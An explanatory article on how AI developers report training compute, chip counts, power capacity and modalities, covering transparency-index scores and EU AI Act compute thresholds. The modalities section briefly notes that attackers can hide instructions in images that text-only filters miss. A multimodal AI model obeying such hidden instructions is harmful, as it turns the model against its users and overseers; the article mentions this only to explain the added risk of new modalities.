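# How frontier AI developers report training compute and plans for new modalities, and how to check what they say

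## Compute, clusters and modalities: what the words mean

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. When one of them releases a model or announces a data centre, it usually says something about the computing power involved ("compute") and the kinds of data the model handles or will handle, such as text, images, speech or video. It may give a number of chips in one announcement and a number of gigawatts in the next, perhaps with a promise to add video. Chip counts and gigawatts measure different things, and a reader who confuses them can be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

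Policymakers care about compute because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) repeat the usual case for using it as a regulatory measure, which is that it tracks capability and risk and that outsiders can verify it. Several laws therefore impose duties on developers above a set amount of training compute. The correlation between compute and capability is loose, though. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), a small genomics model from that non-profit competes with one forty times its size despite using about 1,980 times less training compute. Investors treat the same numbers as a sign of demand for chips. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote in September 2026 that another 400,000 of the company's chips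 would come online next, 许 told readers of a Chinese financial site, in *黄仁勋：AGI已到来！*, that demand from the leading AI customers was still growing.

### Operations, speed and chips

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of numbers that may have a fractional part. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second, and relates to FLOP as kilometres per hour relate to kilometres. People write "FLOPS" and "FLOPs" for either, so the spelling doesn't reliably show which is meant. In *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, Hall (2026) mentions models "trained up to 1e23 FLOPs", which refers to a total number of operations, written out as a 1 followed by 23 zeros.

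Most of the chips that do this work are GPUs (graphics processing units), which carry out many simple calculations at once. Nvidia sells the most common ones, and Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips do the same job. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a peak speed of 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format. At that speed, one H100 would perform about 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a day. Nvidia normally quotes twice that speed because its figure is "with sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents how the research organisation estimates the size of data centres, halves Nvidia's figure on the understanding that most frontier training runs don't use the shortcut.

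Because chips differ so much, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same total peak 8-bit speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* rates Google's TPUv7 at about 2.3 times the speed of an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion is based on chip specifications, so two fleets with the same total can perform differently in practice.

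Huang's post about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released a few days before, shows how much a GPU count can depend on the unit. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reported that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs. The Korean reporter 박 (2026), in *젠슨 황 "GPU 40만개 추가 가동"…AI 인프라 더 커진다*, quoted the post as naming "Grace Blackwell NVLink72" and wrote of 100,000 "systems". An NVLink72 system contains 72 GPUs, so 100,000 of them would contain 7.2 million. The figure could also refer to "superchips", in which Nvidia packages these GPUs in pairs, and 100,000 of those would contain 200,000 GPUs.

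In Epoch AI's experience, industry sources who write this way usually mean single GPUs, and that is almost certainly the meaning here. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts all the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, for all purposes, at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. According to a headline linked from 许's article, OpenAI's president called Astra the first model trained on 100,000 GPUs.

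### Clusters and training runs

A cluster is a group of chips networked closely enough to share one training job. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a single flat network that can connect hundreds of thousands of Nvidia GPUs. A cluster can span several buildings, as Meta's Prometheus does in New Albany, Ohio. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes its hundreds of thousands of GPUs as functioning like one machine, with about a million planned.

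A training run is one continuous process that produces a model's weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Frontier companies publish little about their runs, but Open Athena's Marin project publishes nearly everything, which makes it a convenient example. In August 2026 it started its largest run, training a model with 535 billion parameters (23 billion active at a time) on 18 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Hall expected the main stage to last about three months.

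No training run reaches its chips' peak speed, because the chips spend part of their time waiting for memory or for one another. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a run achieves, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30 to 50% as typical for large runs. At 40%, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would take about two weeks to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, a quantity that recurs in AI legislation. The same cluster would perform eight times as much in four months, and the model from either run could be described as "trained on 100,000 GPUs".

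Developers sometimes publish a percentage that looks like utilisation but measures something else. Lee and colleagues report "goodput" above 85% for the pretraining of Meta's Muse Wonder models. Goodput reflects the time lost when faults slow or stop the job, so a run can have 85% goodput and 40% utilisation. Faults are common at this scale. Meta's runs averaged one interruption per 47,000 GPU-hours, which would mean one every 28 minutes on 100,000 GPUs.

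Training also has stages, and a published figure may cover only some of them:

- **Pretraining** comes first and teaches the model to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text and other data.
- **Fine-tuning** continues the training on a much smaller, selected set of examples, for instance good answers to questions.
- **Reinforcement learning** has the model attempt tasks, scores the attempts, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

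"Post-training" means everything after pretraining, including reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning lowers utilisation because the model spends so much of the time writing out its attempts. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assumed utilisation of 15 to 35% for pretraining and fine-tuning at two Chinese companies. For reinforcement learning, they assumed 5 to 20% in the body of the article and 1 to 10% in its appendix. The compute used therefore depends on which stage had the 100,000 GPUs and for how long, and Huang's sentence doesn't specify either.

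### Four quantities that announcements confuse

The number of *chips owned* is the loosest guide to the compute behind any particular model. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies, as Epoch AI points out, while Google and Meta own far more than their frontier labs get. Purchased chips may also sit unused until a building is ready. Epoch AI tries to count chips once they are ready to install, which can be well before they come online. Huang's further 400,000 GPUs count, at best, as chips owned. 박 noted that Huang gave no purpose or date for them and did not connect them with Astra.

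The number of chips running at a site is easier to check, because outsiders can inspect the site. But some of the chips will be idle, and others will be busy with something else. ServerNews' *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов* (2026), relaying a report in The Register based on Meta's own information, says that over 11% of the chips in Meta's Prometheus cluster had failed or were standing by as spares. Many chips at a typical site do inference, which means running finished models for users. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) cautions that a data centre may split its capacity among several users and many jobs.

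Huang's figure of 100,000 is the number of *chips used for one run*. Calculating the amount of computation from it also requires the type of chip, the length of the run and the utilisation.

*Training compute* in the strict sense is the number of operations used on one model. Legal thresholds refer to this quantity, and comparisons of capability need it, but people differ on which operations to count. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* counts only the final training run. On that count, OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5 than for the older GPT-4.5, although it probably used more to develop GPT-5 once experiments are included.

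A final training run uses much less compute than the whole project. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, compared with 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese developers. Final runs' share of actual operations could be higher than their share of spending, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently. Casper and colleagues object to narrow counts because they leave out so much of the work behind a model. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose reported direct cost of under $6 million left out the cost of the stronger model it learned from.

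### Three meanings of "one gigawatt"

Companies increasingly describe compute by the electricity it needs. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, and the city of San Diego draws about 0.8 GW on average. OpenAI has disclosed its capacity this way for three years running: roughly 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Power tracks the number of chips fairly well but their speed less well, because newer chips do more computation per watt. In 2025 OpenAI's power roughly tripled, while its H100-equivalents grew about four and a half times, by Epoch AI's estimate.

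The larger problem is that a power figure depends on where the power is measured. GPUs are parts of servers, which also contain ordinary processors, memory and networking. IT power is the total drawn by the servers and the switches and management machines that support them. The building also needs power for cooling and lighting, and loses some electricity on the way in. Epoch AI estimates that at peak the servers draw 1.53 times as much as their GPUs alone, that IT power is 1.14 times server power, and that the whole facility draws 1.4 times its IT power. For the giant cloud companies, which build more efficiently, Epoch's default ratio of facility power to IT power is 1.2. With the ratio of 1.4, "one gigawatt" works out as follows.

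| If the gigawatt means | GPUs alone | AI servers | IT power | Whole facility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power for the AI servers | 0.65 GW | 1 GW | 1.14 GW | 1.60 GW |
| IT power | 0.57 GW | 0.88 GW | 1 GW | 1.40 GW |
| Power for the whole facility | 0.41 GW | 0.63 GW | 0.71 GW | 1 GW |

A company with a gigawatt of server power thus has about 1.6 times as many chips as a company with a gigawatt of facility power. The cost per gigawatt also depends on which kind of power is measured. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers hub* put the capital cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Epoch's current methodology puts it at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power and typically $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. Most of the difference between the three figures comes from these different measures of power, rather than from disagreement or falling prices. Meta's *Building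 Prometheus* (2026) promises "1-gigawatt of capacity", which could refer to any row of the table.

Capacity also differs from consumption. Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, projected that generative AI worldwide would be consuming 5 GW of IT power by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the capacity of all AI data centres at about 30 GW in the last quarter of that year. Cooling and other overheads explain only a little of the gap. The rest comes from idle capacity, non-generative AI, and presumably differences between the two models.

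### Modalities

A modality is a kind of data that a model takes in or puts out. Translating a photo of a foreign menu uses image input, and making a picture from a typed description uses image output. A model can have either ability without the other, so "Video coming soon" may mean that a model will be able to answer questions about a clip or that it will be able to make one.

A claim about modalities may also describe the app rather than the model. Meta's *Infrastructure Explained* describes a hypothetical traveller who asks the Meta AI app aloud for vegan restaurants and receives a written list with a map. The traveller can't tell whether the underlying model, Muse Spark, processed the sound itself. The app could have turned the speech into text first, and an ordinary mapping service could have drawn the map.

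Companies use the word "multimodal" for both joined systems and natively multimodal models. In a joined system, one model transcribes the user's speech, a second works out a reply from the transcript, and a third reads the reply aloud. This is adequate for finding a restaurant, but not for a language student who asks "How was my accent?", because the transcript doesn't record the accent. A natively multimodal model has trained on sound and text together and receives the recording itself, so it at least has the information it needs to answer.

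A new modality adds uses, such as describing a street to a blind person or holding a phone call, and risks that a text-only model doesn't have. A fraudster can use a model that produces speech to imitate the voice of a victim's relative. An attacker can hide instructions in an image, where a filter that reads only text will miss them. A developer's safety tests of the text-only version don't cover either risk.

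## What developers publish about compute, and what they withhold

In July 2024, Meta published nearly all the key figures on the compute used to train Llama 3.1, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download). The largest version had 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens using up to 16,000 H100 GPUs. Meta reported that pretraining used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and that training took 30.84 million GPU-hours. OpenAI had withheld all of these figures from the technical report it released with GPT-4 sixteen months earlier. Most announcements since then have disclosed less than Meta did but more than OpenAI, and how much a reader can conclude depends on which quantity the developer gives.

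### What each kind of figure supports

A FLOP total is the only figure that readers can compare directly with a legal threshold or another model's total. Meta's total shows that Llama 3.1 stayed well below 10²⁶ FLOP, and readers don't need to know which chips were used or how long they ran. The total covers only pretraining. This left out little compute in 2024, but the same omission could be large for a model that has had heavy reinforcement learning.

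GPU-hours give only an upper limit on training compute, because they don't show how much of the chips' peak speed was used. In December 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same peak 8-bit speed. At that speed, the chips would have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the reported time. At realistic utilisation, training used far less.

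Readers can estimate GPU-hours from a developer's reported carbon emissions. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) quotes Meta's estimate that training Llama 4 emitted 1,999 tonnes of CO₂ equivalent. If the power came from an average American grid, which emits roughly 0.38 kg per kilowatt-hour, and each H100 drew about 700 watts, training took about 7.5 million GPU-hours. Meta reported 7.38 million. This method works only because Meta gave emissions based on the local grid. Meta also reported zero tonnes after purchases of renewable energy, and GPU-hours can't be estimated from that figure.

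A parameter count alone isn't enough to estimate training compute, which also depends on the number of training tokens. When xAI (now SpaceXAI) released the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024, anyone could confirm that the model had 314 billion parameters, but xAI didn't give the number of training tokens. Training a model on ten trillion tokens takes five times as much compute as training it on two trillion.

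OpenAI gave a cluster size for GPT-6 Astra, which came out on 3 September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the company's largest training run had used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. Aidan Clark, an OpenAI research vice-president, told reporters that the GPUs were for pretraining, according to *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (吕, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed that it was the company's first run on that many GPUs, in an interview quoted in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*.

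These statements specify the unit and the stage of training, which Huang's post left open, but not how long the run lasted. They imply that OpenAI can run a single job of this size and that its earlier runs used fewer GPUs, but a reader can't calculate the total FLOP without guessing the duration.

A claim about relative compute can be checked only if the baseline is known. Meta stated that Llama 3.1 took almost 50 times the compute of the largest Llama 2, and anyone can check this because Meta had published the parameter and training token counts of both models. When xAI launched Grok 3 in February 2025, it claimed ten times the compute of previous state-of-the-art models without naming them. If the baseline was Llama 3.1, Grok 3 used 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but a baseline with half of Llama 3.1's compute would halve that figure.

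A relative claim may also apply to only one stage of training. In July 2025 xAI said it had trained Grok 4 with more than ten times as much reinforcement learning as before, on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs. If Grok 3 had used 100 units of compute for pretraining and 10 for reinforcement learning, increasing only the reinforcement learning tenfold would raise the total from 110 to 200, which is less than double. xAI didn't publish the real proportions, which may be different.

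Some developers give no figure. In the GPT-4 technical report of March 2023, OpenAI withheld the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and the safety implications of large models. It did include charts of compute to show that it had predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models with at most a thousandth of its compute. OpenAI scaled these charts so that GPT-4's compute equalled 1, so they give the ratios between models but not the total. A missing figure is not evidence that a model is especially large. OpenAI published no total for GPT-5 either, and Epoch AI estimates that it took less training compute than the older GPT-4.5.

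### OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

OpenAI has said more about hardware since 2023, but not in the documents written to describe its models. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its capabilities, tests and safeguards. The section on data and training in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has three short paragraphs on data filtering, reinforcement learning and the comparability of test scores. It includes no FLOP total, chip count, parameter count or token count. The main text of the launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes scores on dozens of tests but no compute figure.

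The figure of 100,000 GPUs came out in a press briefing, an interview and a supplier's social media post, which affects how far a reader can rely on it. Remarks at a briefing have no change log like the dated one OpenAI keeps for the system card, which had six entries in the first month, including one that corrects misconfigured health evaluations.

OpenAI's published details about training hardware have grown from one model to the next. When it launched GPT-5.2, OpenAI named the chips in its training infrastructure generally (H100s, H200s and GB200s), as Wccftech reported. For GPT-5.5, it also disclosed that training took place in Abilene, Texas, on Oracle's cloud and Nvidia's GB200 systems, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Adds 3GW Compute Capacity in Last 90 Days Alone*. The details for Astra included a rough number of GPUs. These disclosures describe the machines but not how long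 they ran or at what utilisation.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a form required by EU law, gives more information about training than the system card does. In it, the company ticks boxes for more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. The form has no field for compute, but several answers bear on it. OpenAI states that Astra is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model, which rules out the possibility that most of the computation took place under another model's name. It gives May 2026 as the end of its web crawling for Astra and 6 August, four weeks before release, as the latest date for any of the data. These dates suggest that some training continued into the summer, but they don't show when pretraining began or ended.

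OpenAI also says the form applies to all later releases in the model's lifecycle, so later versions of Astra can appear without new figures.

Anthropic discloses less. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI about Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. Without a parameter or token count, outsiders have to estimate the compute from the hardware Anthropic rents or from the model's performance. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the September successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, are configurations of a single model with different safeguards, so anyone adding up Anthropic's training compute should count them once.

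### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The widest comparison of developers is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers from Stanford, Princeton and other universities have compiled since 2023. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues drew up 100 yes-or-no indicators, of which 34 concern the resources that go into a model, 30 the model itself and 36 its use. Nine of the first group concern compute:

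- the amount used in the final training run
- the amount including experiments
- the duration of the final run
- the number and type of chips
- the compute provider
- energy use
- carbon emissions
- water use
- the division of compute among the company's teams

The researchers asked 23 companies to report on their flagship models as of May 2025, and seven did. For six others, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, the researchers compiled reports from public documents and used an AI agent to look for anything they had missed. Two people scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then contest their draft scores or clarify their disclosures, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

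The final average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, Mistral's from 55 to 18, and OpenAI's by 14 points. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the researchers' own announcement, links the changes to conduct such as Meta's failure to release a technical report for Llama 4 and Google's delay in releasing documents for Gemini 2.5, which was long enough that British lawmakers took up the matter.

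The two averages exaggerate the decline, however. Only nine of the 100 indicators are the same as in 2024. Of the rest, 55 are new, and the researchers deliberately made several others stricter. They also scored four companies for the first time, and all four did badly. Without them, the 2025 average would be about 49. Fewer companies took part, which also tends to lower scores, because in 2024 many had used their reports to disclose information for the first time. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% the year before.

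The result on compute is more reliable, since Wan and colleagues left those indicators largely unchanged. Companies met 26% of them on average, but most of that came from IBM and Writer, which both sell AI to businesses and met all nine. The other eleven companies averaged 12%. In 2024, multiple companies disclosed FLOP totals for the first time, but in 2025 only IBM and Writer disclosed the compute used in their final training runs.

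AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, was one of the companies that stopped disclosing compute. In 2024 it reported using 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a sixtieth of Llama 3.1's total, and also gave figures for energy and carbon. In 2025, when the researchers scored its model Jamba 1.6, it gave none of the three. AI21 hasn't retracted the 2024 figure, but readers can no longer track its compute from year to year. It still ranked third in the Index overall, so a developer can score well without disclosing compute.

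The table shows how many indicators some of the companies met. "Model information" covers the model's basic properties, its detailed architecture, the models it derives from, and the compute and time it needs for a stated task.

| Developer and model | Compute (of 9) | Model information (of 4) | Size of training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | 0 | 0 | Withheld |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 0 | 1 | Withheld |
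| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 1 | 0 | Withheld |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 1 | 0 | Withheld |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 2 | 3 | Disclosed |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 1 | 3 | Disclosed |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | 3 | Disclosed |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | 9 | 3 | Disclosed |
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 9 | 4 | Disclosed |

A single point in the compute column reflects very little disclosure. Nine of the thirteen companies named their compute provider, and exactly nine scored above zero, so Google, xAI and Alibaba must each have earned their one point for naming whose computers they used. Google and xAI were therefore hardly more open about compute than OpenAI, which scored zero. OpenAI would probably score higher for Astra than it did for o3, because it has named the site and given a rough number of GPUs, and Nvidia has disclosed the type.

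The compute score, however, makes Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta look more secretive than they are. All three release their models' weights, which makes the parameter count public, and disclose the size of their training data. Those two numbers are enough for a fair estimate of pretraining compute. An outsider can therefore learn more about the compute behind Qwen 3, which scored one point for compute, than about the compute behind Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 or o3. Wan and colleagues observe that developers disclose the least about compute for the models that probably used the most, according to Epoch AI's estimates.

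Six companies scored zero on model information: Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. The category includes modalities, but these companies do disclose what kinds of data their models handle. The researchers list the modalities of all thirteen models and record, for example, that Gemini 2.5 takes in text, images, audio and video. The indicator for basic properties requires input modality, output modality, size, components and architecture together, so a company that withholds the parameter count fails it however clearly it describes the rest.

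Wan and colleagues published their paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, but the December 2025 edition is still the latest on the project's website. The scores in that edition are for models that are now more than a year old, and developers may have changed what they disclose since then. Meta's engineers, for instance, have described in some detail how they trained the Muse Wonder models, including the rate of hardware faults.

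### Reasons for silence

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, recommends a "trust but verify" approach and argues that more transparency would help accountability, competition and public confidence. Developers still have reasons to keep quiet about compute, some better than others.

Competition is the most obvious motive for withholding compute figures, and it seems the most reasonable. A rival who knows a model's training compute can compare it with the model's test scores to see how efficiently the developer trains. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a white paper on how companies should account for the AI services they buy, accepts that developers have legitimate business reasons to protect their hardware utilisation and the length of a training run. These are the two facts missing from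 OpenAI's statements about Astra.

Wan and colleagues reply that company choice matters more than market pressure, since that pressure hasn't stopped IBM from disclosing everything they asked about compute. Their argument would be stronger if IBM or Writer trained frontier models. IBM puts the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, including $2 million for the final pretraining run, and Writer's model cost $7 to 8 million. Rivals can learn little from such figures. Llama 3.1 is a better precedent because it was close to the frontier when Meta published its figures, though Meta had less to protect because it was giving the weights away.

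Developers talk freely about compute when the number is flattering. xAI advertised its 200,000 GPUs and OpenAI its 100,000, which neither would have done if scale itself were the secret. They withhold the details a rival would need to work out their efficiency from that scale.

Developers could protect that and still inform the public by reporting compute in coarse bands, if the bands are well chosen. Those in the EU's form for training data are too wide. The middle band for text runs from a billion to 10 trillion tokens, a factor of 10,000, and the top band has no upper limit. Llama 3.1 passed 10 trillion tokens in 2024, and the non-profit Marin model is training on 18 trillion, so both belong in the same band as GPT-6 Astra. Compute bands that each spanned a factor of ten, with new ones added at the top as models grew, would show which side of a legal threshold a model was on. Rivals would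 learn little from them that they couldn't already guess from the chip counts.

Withholding figures can also hurt a developer. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* cites research finding that outside benchmarks overstate the energy used to run models by 4 to 20 times, because they miss the energy savings from large-scale use. In an older case, Google measured the emissions from training a model at 1/88 of what outsiders had estimated. The white paper concludes that developers would look better if they published. This is persuasive for energy but less so for training compute, where an overestimate may not hurt a developer because investors and customers tend to see a large number as a sign of strength.

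Some companies that declined to take part in the Index gave weaker reasons. One said it was too busy. Another told Wan and colleagues that this sort of transparency wasn't appropriate for a company that serves businesses, although the three highest scorers all serve businesses.

One possible reading of the safety argument in the GPT-4 report is that disclosure could help someone steal or sabotage the model. A FLOP total would be of no use to such an attacker. The location of the data centre would be more useful, and OpenAI has announced that. Wan and colleagues point out that Anthropic and Google cite security as a reason for withholding other facts but disclose how they guard their models' weights, which is closer to what a thief would want to know.

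The other fear, which is harder to dismiss, is that a published total shows everybody, including hostile governments, how much computation a dangerous capability takes. Even a range spanning a factor of ten would help a state decide whether to build its own model. Confidential reporting handles this problem better because only the regulator gets the exact number, but the public then has to trust the regulator to check it.

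Finally, a single compute total is less informative than it used to be. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for less than a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. OpenAI also states in its EU summary that it used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to generate training data for Astra. A count of Astra's own training run would leave out the compute used to generate that data and to train the three older models. A company could reasonably worry that readers would compare its total with a rival's that covered different work.

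But this is a reason to publish two or three numbers, with a note on what each one covers. The Index has developers report compute for the final run separately from the total with experiments, and IBM and Writer provide both. The distinction matters because the final run's share of the cost can vary widely. Wan and colleagues estimate that compute for the final run made up about 20% of the cost of IBM's model and 80% of the cost of Writer's. Bommasani and colleagues take a similar view of legal thresholds, which they call "often imperfect but necessary". They advise lawmakers to update the values over time and to replace measures that have stopped working.

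## What the law makes developers disclose

The EU's AI Act requires developers to calculate their training compute and keep the figure ready for regulators, but not to publish it. American law requires less disclosure about compute, although California requires developers to publish which kinds of output a model produces. Investors sometimes learn more than the public learns through EU or American disclosure laws, because a company selling shares has to describe the contracts it depends on.

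### Which models the EU rules cover

The AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A general-purpose model is one that can do a wide range of tasks competently. Because that is hard to measure, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a simpler test. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language (as text or speech) or turn text into images or video. The 6 × 10²³ FLOP that AI21 Labs reported in 2024 is above the compute threshold.

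The modality condition applies only to a model's outputs. A model that takes in security footage and outputs only an alarm signal doesn't meet it, however much compute its training took, but would if the developer then trained it to describe the footage in words. Meeting both the compute and modality conditions is only an indication that a model is general-purpose. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP purely to transcribe speech meets both, but the Commission wouldn't treat it as general-purpose because it does one narrow job. The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

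According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer of a qualifying model must keep technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. OpenAI's form for GPT-6 Astra is a summary of this kind. Developers of free and open-source models can skip the first two duties unless the model falls into the Act's higher tier.

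That tier begins at 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act presumes that a model above this threshold matches the most advanced ones and poses "systemic risk", meaning risk on a scale that could affect the whole EU market. Llama 3.1, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is well over the threshold. The developer of such a model must test it for serious risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will.

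A large cluster can do a lot of training in two weeks. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about a day and a half. The guidelines therefore expect developers to estimate total training compute before the main pretraining run starts, and to notify the Commission then if the estimate is over the threshold. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) consider this realistic in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. They think developers typically know whether a model will exceed the threshold one to three weeks before pretraining begins.

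In the notification, the developer gives its compute estimate in FLOP to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵, and explains how it reached that estimate. The developer can argue that its model isn't among the most advanced, but the duties still apply while the Commission considers the argument.

OpenAI's 100,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs are faster than H100s, so Astra must have passed the threshold very early in its training. If OpenAI followed the guidelines, the Commission has had an estimate of Astra's training compute since before the main run. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but the list doesn't have to include their compute.

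Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP. They argue that the current one covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that regulators can properly evaluate only a limited number. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. It can also designate a model below the threshold if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent, which reduces the risk of raising the threshold.

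### What counts towards the threshold

For the 10²⁵ threshold, developers have to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, not just the final training run, though the guidelines list several exceptions. The guidelines cover synthetic data, which is training material that a model has generated; distillation, which trains a model to imitate another one, called the teacher; and reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning.

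Suppose a developer used the following amounts of compute on one model and the work around it. The numbers are invented.

| Activity | Compute (10²⁴ FLOP) | Counts? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 7 | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1 | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data that the developer used | 0.3 | Yes |
| Generating the rest of that data, which it discarded | 2.7 | Yes |
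| Training the teacher model | 40 | No |
| Training a reward model | 0.5 | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | 0.5 | No |
| Exploratory experiments | 3 | No |

The total that counts under the law is 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the developer must notify the Commission. Two other totals would also describe the project honestly: 8.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP without the discarded data, which is below the threshold, and 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP with everything included.

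Discarded data can be hard to classify. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute used to generate all 100. But if it generates data as an experiment, decides the method has failed and discards all the data, it doesn't have to count any of that compute. A developer close to the threshold therefore has an incentive to describe discarded data as a failed experiment.

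Under the rules, the compute that the older GPT models used to generate training data for Astra counts unless the data is publicly accessible, but the compute used to train those models doesn't. Casper and colleagues criticised this kind of omission. However, the Commission's approach avoids counting a teacher model's training compute again for every model that learns from it.

A narrower definition applies to models without systemic risk. Their developers count only the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters, so they exclude all compute used to generate synthetic data.

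Developers may calculate the total from their hardware use or from the model's design. They count every operation equally whatever its numerical precision, so switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic doesn't lower the total. The estimate must be accurate to within 30%, in the developer's best judgement. If a developer reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the true figure may be anywhere from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.17 × 10²⁵, and the top of that range is over the threshold. The margin also makes the second significant figure in a notification less informative than it looks, since a report of 2.3 × 10²⁵ is compatible with anything from 1.6 × 10²⁵ to 3.0 × 10²⁵.

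### Who receives the figures

The standard form for the documentation for regulators, the *Model Documentation Form*, is part of a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. The Act itself requires companies to document their compute, whether or not they sign the code. When the code came out in July 2025, Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission warns that companies outside the code may receive more requests for information.

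The form divides its readers into three groups. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, gets the most precise figures. National authorities get rougher figures, and companies that build products on the model get even less detail.

| Information | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
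| Training time | Days, and chip-days for each type of chip | One of four ranges | Nothing |
| Parameters | Two significant figures | One of eight ranges | One of eight ranges |
| Amount of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Nothing |
| Energy used in training | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | Nothing |
| Input and output modalities | Yes, with size limits | Yes | Yes, with size limits |

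For Llama 3.1, the AI Office would see 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a national authority would see 10²⁵. A company building an app on the model would see no compute figure, only a parameter range of 100 to 500 billion. For Astra, the AI Office would see the training time in its own entry, a figure OpenAI left out of its public statements.

National authorities thus learn a model's training compute only to within about a factor of ten. This is a problem for models close to a threshold. The form doesn't specify whether to round, so a developer could enter 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP as either 10²⁴ or 10²⁵.

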